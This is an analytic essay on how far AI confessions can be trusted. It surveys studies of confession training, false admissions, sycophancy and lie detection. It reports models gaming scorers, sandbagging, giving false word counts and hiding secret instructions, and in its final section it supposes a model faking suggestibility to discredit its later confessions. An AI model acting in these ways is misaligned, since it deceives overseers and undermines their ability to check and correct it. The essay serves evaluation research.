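OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess truthfully after answering. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its main answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards a model's better answers. A separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty, and what the model confesses doesn't affect the reward for its main answer.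 A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing 4.4% of the time on average. As worded, this is a share of all test cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. That share would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

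The announcement's text gives no percentage for false confessions, which appear only as one of four outcomes in a chart. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model had not misbehaved, it mostly denied misbehaving or did not mention it, both before and after confession training. "Mostly" is too vague to show what share of confessions are false. If 50 of 1,000 answers involve misbehaviour and the model confesses to 45 of them, a 1% false confession rate on the other 950 answers would make about 10 of its 55 confessions false. A 20% rate would make 190 of its 235 confessions false.

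Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. A model might have a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer with a fake solution, so cheating earns more reward on average. When it confesses afterwards, it can point to the cheating, and if the scorer accepts that evidence more than half the time, an honest confession earns more than another attempt to fool the scorer. In one experiment, the model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it labelled its sentences with false word counts. The scorer counted poorly and often accepted these labels, but the model's confessions became more accurate during training, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

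The argument should also discourage false confessions, because a model that did nothing wrong has no evidence to show. But it depends on the scorer being able to check the claim. A scorer can count the words in a letter but may find no trace of a hidden goal in the answer. Barak and colleagues tested for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation) and saw an apparent decline on that test after training. Most of the misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a threshold.

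### Models that admit to behaviours they were not trained to show

The clearest figures on false admissions come from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked three models 40 questions about each of four behaviours that the models' developers had not trained them to show. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model that many researchers still use to build test models, and two newer Qwen models from Alibaba.

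| Behaviour | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing academic citations | 8 of 40 (20%) | 1 (2.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Dodging requests that could harm animals | 8 (20%) | 0 | 1 (2.5%) |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 8 (20%) | 0 | 1 (2.5%) |
| Promoting itself over other models | 7 (17.5%) | 0 | 1 (2.5%) |
| All four | 31 of 160 (19%) | 1 of 160 (0.6%) | 4 of 160 (2.5%) |

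Language models sometimes invent citations without being trained to, so a few of the admissions in the first row may be partly true. That cannot explain Llama's answers about Anthropic researchers, which were yes just as often.

Cooney and colleagues also asked 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to 3 of the 11 and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to 6. Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models made no false admissions. Llama 3.1 8B's answers also contradict one another. According to them, it sandbagged only on one programming test, only on certain security tasks, only on a set of school mathematics problems, and on everything. At most one of these can be true, so a developer could tell the model was unreliable without knowing anything about its training.

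A true admission can be nearly useless as evidence if the model also admits to most things that are untrue of it. Willow, one of the models in the comparison, had learned to sandbag on the mathematics problems and admitted it. It also admitted to seven of eight false accusations, including that it had been trained to attack humanity.

An AI's confession can also depend on how the question is worded. Cooney and colleagues questioned a model with a real hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers. The model answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?", though the questions mean the same thing. The original Llama model, which had no such objective, gave the same two answers, so the yes can't be taken as a successful confession.

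The results from the full list of questions are even less encouraging. On 11 questions, a truthful answer from the model with the hidden objective would have been an admission. That model made 3 of these admissions. The original model made 4, all of them false, so an admission on these questions was slightly more likely to be false than true.

### What an admission is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has some hidden behaviour, and that a model with the behaviour would admit to it 60% of the time. The 60% is an assumption. Among 1,000 such models, 50 have the behaviour and 30 of those admit to it. If innocent models have a false admission rate of 20%, close to Llama's, 190 of the other 950 also admit to it, and the chance that an admission is true is

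30 / (30 + 190) ≈ 14%.

At a false admission rate of 2.5%, only about 24 innocent models confess, and the chance that a confession is true rises to 30/54, or about 56%. A confession from the second model is therefore four times as likely to be true as one from the first. A denial means nearly the same from either model, lowering the 5% chance of guilt to 2.6% for the first and 2.1% for the second.

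The table applies the same 5% starting point to other measured rates.

| Case | True admissions | False admissions | Likelihood ratio | Chance an admission is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's rate, rounded | 60% (assumed) | 20% | 3 | 14% |
| Qwen 3.6's rate | 60% (assumed) | 2.5% | 24 | 56% |
| Questions about exploiting scoring systems | 3 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 0.75 | 4% |
| Introspection adapter, sandbagging | 33.0% | 15.8% | 2.1 | 10% |
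| GPT-4.1 after self-report training | about 97% | 1% | 97 | 84% |

The fourth row comes from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Shenoy and colleagues used hundreds of models with known implanted behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They then applied it to two sandbagging models that ten other methods had failed to identify reliably. A third of these models' responses included a claim of some kind of sandbagging, but so did about a sixth of the responses from similar models that were not sandbagging. Shenoy and colleagues say a main limitation of the method is that models can describe behaviours they don't have.

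The last row comes from Li and colleagues, who trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples. In each one, the model gave a right or wrong answer to a school-level question and then said truthfully which it was. They then gave the model longer tasks, sometimes with a secret instruction, such as to book flights only on one expensive airline and tell nobody. Before the training, the model never admitted to the secret instruction when they asked. Afterwards it nearly always did, and it made false admissions in 0 to 1% of control runs, which had no secret instruction. The 97% is calculated from their combined accuracy score (an F1 of 0.98), assuming a false admission rate of 1%.

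This is by far the best result in the table, but it concerns a goal written in the model's instructions, which the model can read while it answers. A goal acquired in training is harder to report, and Li and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to such goals.

All these rates are also uncertain. For Qwen 3.6, 4 admissions in 160 questions are compatible with an underlying rate from about 0.7% to 6.3%. The chance that an admission is true would be 82% at the lowest rate and 33% at the highest. The real uncertainty is wider, because 40 questions about one behaviour are not independent tests.

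### A Yield and a Shift for language models

An AI version of Yield would use leading questions about behaviours that the developer has good reason to think are absent, and count how many the model accepts. For Shift, the tester would tell the model that it had made a number of errors, ask everything again and count the changed answers. An invented example shows how it might work for a model with no hidden behaviours:

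| Question | First answer | Answer after the criticism | Yield | Change towards admission | Change towards denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which customers do you give weaker passwords? | New ones | New ones | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Do you hold back on coding tests? | No | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Why do you favour one airline over cheaper ones? | My training | I don't | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do you always try your best on tests? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

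This model would have a Shift of 3 on the human test, because Shift counts every change. In the AI version, the tester knows the right answers and can separate the two false admissions that the criticism produced from the one that it corrected.

Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) shows why the direction of the changes matters. They tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, and some of their questions were arithmetic problems with known answers. When a user expressed the opposite opinion, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones (a difference of 51 percentage points). Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A score that counted only changed answers would treat corrections and new errors alike as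 signs of susceptibility.

The same experiments suggest that a tester shouldn't add the AI versions of Yield and Shift together. Huang and Zhang asked ten of the models to judge 240 short moral stories, then replied with either the opposite opinion or a challenge that offered no alternative. The opinion resembles a leading question because it supplies an answer, while the challenge resembles the examiner's criticism. The models ranked similarly across different wordings of the opinion (average correlation 0.82) and across different wordings of the challenge (0.88). But the correlation between the two kinds of pressure was −0.01, so a model's rank on one didn't predict its rank on the other. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. Yield and Shift are also only weakly related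 in people.

The answer format can affect how well the two rankings agree. When Huang and Zhang required a yes or no, the agreement was much higher, at 0.65, but pressure also pushed several models towards saying "no" whatever the question. Counting only the phrasings in which a changed verdict was a "yes" lowered the agreement to 0.34. If "yes" is always the admission in a test of false admissions, a model that starts saying "no" under pressure will seem to resist it. Half of the questions should therefore make "no" the admission, like the last one in the example.

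A tester also needs to know how often answers change without pressure. Huang and Zhang reran every conversation with the user's challenge deleted and subtracted the changes that still occurred from the total. The GSS has no such control, so part of a person's Shift score may reflect inconsistency rather than a response to pressure.

The models yielded most on questions they were unsure about. An opinion stated fairly confidently had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's repeated answers were mixed than when they all agreed. This fits Gudjonsson and Clark's theory, in which people are more suggestible when they are uncertain. An AI model may be far less certain about its own training than about a moral story or a sum. If so, a general sycophancy test could understate how readily it will accept a false claim about itself.

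### Do general scores predict what a model will do?

No published study appears to have tested whether models with higher sycophancy scores make more false admissions. Research on other trait scores gives little reason to expect a strong link.

The simplest score would copy the GCS and ask models how easily they give way. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) included questions of this kind in a comparison of 12 models on nine behavioural tests. When the models knew only what kind of situation to expect, their predictions of their own behaviour correlated at 0.04 with what they did. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer when a user objected, whatever the subject, but it did in the tests. The same model admitted to about a fifth of the behaviours Cooney and colleagues asked about, so it doesn't always err in the same direction.

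Showing models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Asking them about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation (0.28), and using other models' answers about themselves gave a higher one (0.35). A model's account of itself therefore seems to draw mostly on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. This could also explain some false admissions, since a model's training data may include a lot about AI systems with hidden goals. Overall, though, models in this study understated their harmful behaviour, rating themselves 15 points lower than they rated a generic AI agent.

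A highly reliable questionnaire can still be a poor predictor of a model's behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing too often, and gave them to each model 30 times. The answers formed five factors with an alpha of at least 0.93, higher than any reliability reported for the GSS. Yet the scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' responses. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

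Researchers disagree about how stable such scores are when the wording changes. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) cites two 2024 studies in which small changes to the instructions substantially altered models' questionnaire profiles. But in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), most models kept much the same personality profile under two ways of varying the prompt. The results may differ because the studies changed different things or used different models. Even the stable profiles failed to predict behaviour, so stability alone doesn't show that a score can tell us when to trust an AI's confession.

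A rough calculation suggests that even a strong link would leave a model's false admission rate quite uncertain. Suppose that false admission rates centre on 7% and that about two-thirds of models fall within a factor of three of that, from 2.3% to 21%. For a model with an average trait score, a correlation of 0.3 between the score and the logarithm of the rate would narrow that range only to 2.5% to 20%. A correlation of 0.8 would narrow it to 3.6% to 13.5%. With that correlation, the chance that an admitted behaviour was real would range from 19% to 47%, on the same assumptions as before.

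### Asking matched questions instead

The developer can avoid this guesswork by measuring the false admission rate directly. To test a model's admission that it sandbags on coding tests, the tester can ask versions of the model that weren't trained to sandbag the same question, in the same format and at the same point in a conversation. The tester can also ask the suspect model about similar behaviours that it almost certainly lacks. This gives the rate used in the calculation, whereas estimating it from a trait score would require a correlation that nobody has measured.

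A susceptibility score has to come from questions close in topic and format to those that drew the confession. Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to 19% of the questions about the four behaviours, 27% of the sandbagging questions and 36% of the 11 questions about exploiting scoring systems, so one overall rate would mislead even for a single model. Li and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions with full statements as options worked better than open questions, and often better than yes/no ones. Questions about a hidden objective also worked better than questions about harm. When they dropped the opening multiple-choice question from a longer interview, the model denied more and refused more often. A developer can therefore infer little about what the model says in an open conversation from its false admission rate on a yes/no list.

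Where no innocent version exists, rival claims can partly take its place. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use "suggestibility" to mean that a model becomes more confident in a claim merely because someone has stated it. A model that knows nothing about a Korean actor might give 60% confidence to his birth in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to his birth in 1990. Their basic correction is

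adjusted confidence = stated confidence / total confidence in all the rival claims.

If those were the only two years the model found plausible, each would drop to 60/120, or 50%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested a fuller version on factual questions, and it made models' confidence match their accuracy better. Nobody seems to have tried it on admissions, but the small Llama's claims about sandbagging show how it could work. The model accepted four mutually exclusive accounts, so each should get at most a quarter of the confidence. The correction assumes that the rival claims are equally suggestive and cannot be true together, so it would be wrong for behaviours a model could have at once, such as flattery and inventing citations.

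### Cheap retesting and new versions

AI developers can question a nearly identical model that is known to be innocent, which police cannot do with a human suspect. They can use the version from before a particular round of training, or run the same model on the same task without the secret instruction, as Li and colleagues did. They can also repeat an interview from exactly the same starting point. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 controlled replays.

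Repetition removes only random error. If every innocent model claimed sandbagging in exactly 15.8% of its responses, a developer who asked 100 times and got 33 such claims could be almost certain that something was wrong. But innocent models differ, and one with a rate of 33% would produce the same count. Asking Llama the same misleading question 100 times may yield the same false answer 100 times, so comparing the model with innocent ones matters more than the number of repetitions.

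A rate can also go out of date as soon as the developer trains a new version. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times with the same recipe to solve arithmetic puzzles. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which altered only the rounding, moved the admission rate between 19% and 85%. If the false admission rate is 2.5% and the starting point is 5%, an admission is 35% likely to be true when the true admission rate is 26%, and 65% likely when it is 90%.

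These were true admissions of failure, and false admissions might vary less. The main model was also very small by current standards, but eight versions of a model about 20 times larger also varied widely. Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour after failed attempts. Without evidence that such a method works for false admissions, a developer should measure the rate again for every version. People change too, but a defendant's score usually remains meaningful a month later.

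### Test models with unclear beliefs

The false admission rate is easier to measure than the true admission rate, which was assumed to be 60% in the calculation above. To estimate the true admission rate, researchers need models that know they have a hidden behaviour. They usually create these by training a model to behave in a certain way and to deny it.

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model may learn to give wrong answers when a certain phrase appears without representing this as sandbagging. The developers of one set, which includes Willow, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If so, a model that denies sandbagging is mistaken rather than lying, and a "true" admission may be a lucky guess. Research on people faces a similar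 problem with internalized false confessions, in which the person confessing sincerely believes something untrue.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models. To check that these models held the hidden beliefs, they discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and tested whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, a model trained to believe that the user was a woman chose feminine word forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Checking the written reasoning introduces its own bias, because a model that held a belief without revealing it there would fail the check.

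A lie detector could in principle show whether an admission or denial was sincere, but current ones are too weak. Three methods that use a model's internal activity or its answer probabilities had a median accuracy of 81 to 85% when researchers had instructed a model to lie, compared with 50% for guessing. On the new trained models, their median accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. A second AI that read the models' written reasoning reached 82%, partly because of how the researchers had selected the models.

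### A model that pretends to be suggestible

A person can fake a high GSS score, and a capable model might learn to do something similar. Suppose a model normally makes false admissions 2.5% of the time, but recognises the test and admits to 20% of the absent behaviours. If the developer relies on that 20% rate when the model later admits to something real, they will give the admission a 14% chance of being true instead of 56%, and may not investigate.

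No published experiment appears to have shown a model doing this. The closest discussion is by Cooney and colleagues, who worry that a model might tell easily caught lies while a lie detector is being evaluated and subtler ones later. They know of no direct study of that either. In both cases, the model would corrupt the measurement so that people misread later evidence.

A deceptive model would usually do better to deny than to pretend to be suggestible, since a denial already leaves the developer's estimate at 2 to 3%. Pretending would help mainly if the model expected to admit the truth at some point, perhaps because confession training had made denial difficult. The better such training works, the more reason a deceptive model would have to discredit its confessions in advance.

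A developer could look for this by comparing the false admission rate in obvious tests with the rate in conversations that resemble ordinary use, or with the rate for earlier versions of the model. A sudden rise would need an explanation, though Feng and colleagues' results suggest that some large changes may be accidents of training. Cooney and colleagues note that testers can check whether a model has evaded a detector, and so could train models not to evade it. The researchers don't know whether this training would spoil other parts of the evaluation.

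The trick works only if the developer has no evidence except the model's confession. If a model says it deleted a database or sent a file to an outside address, the activity logs can show whether it did, so they are worth checking even if the model has a high false admission rate.
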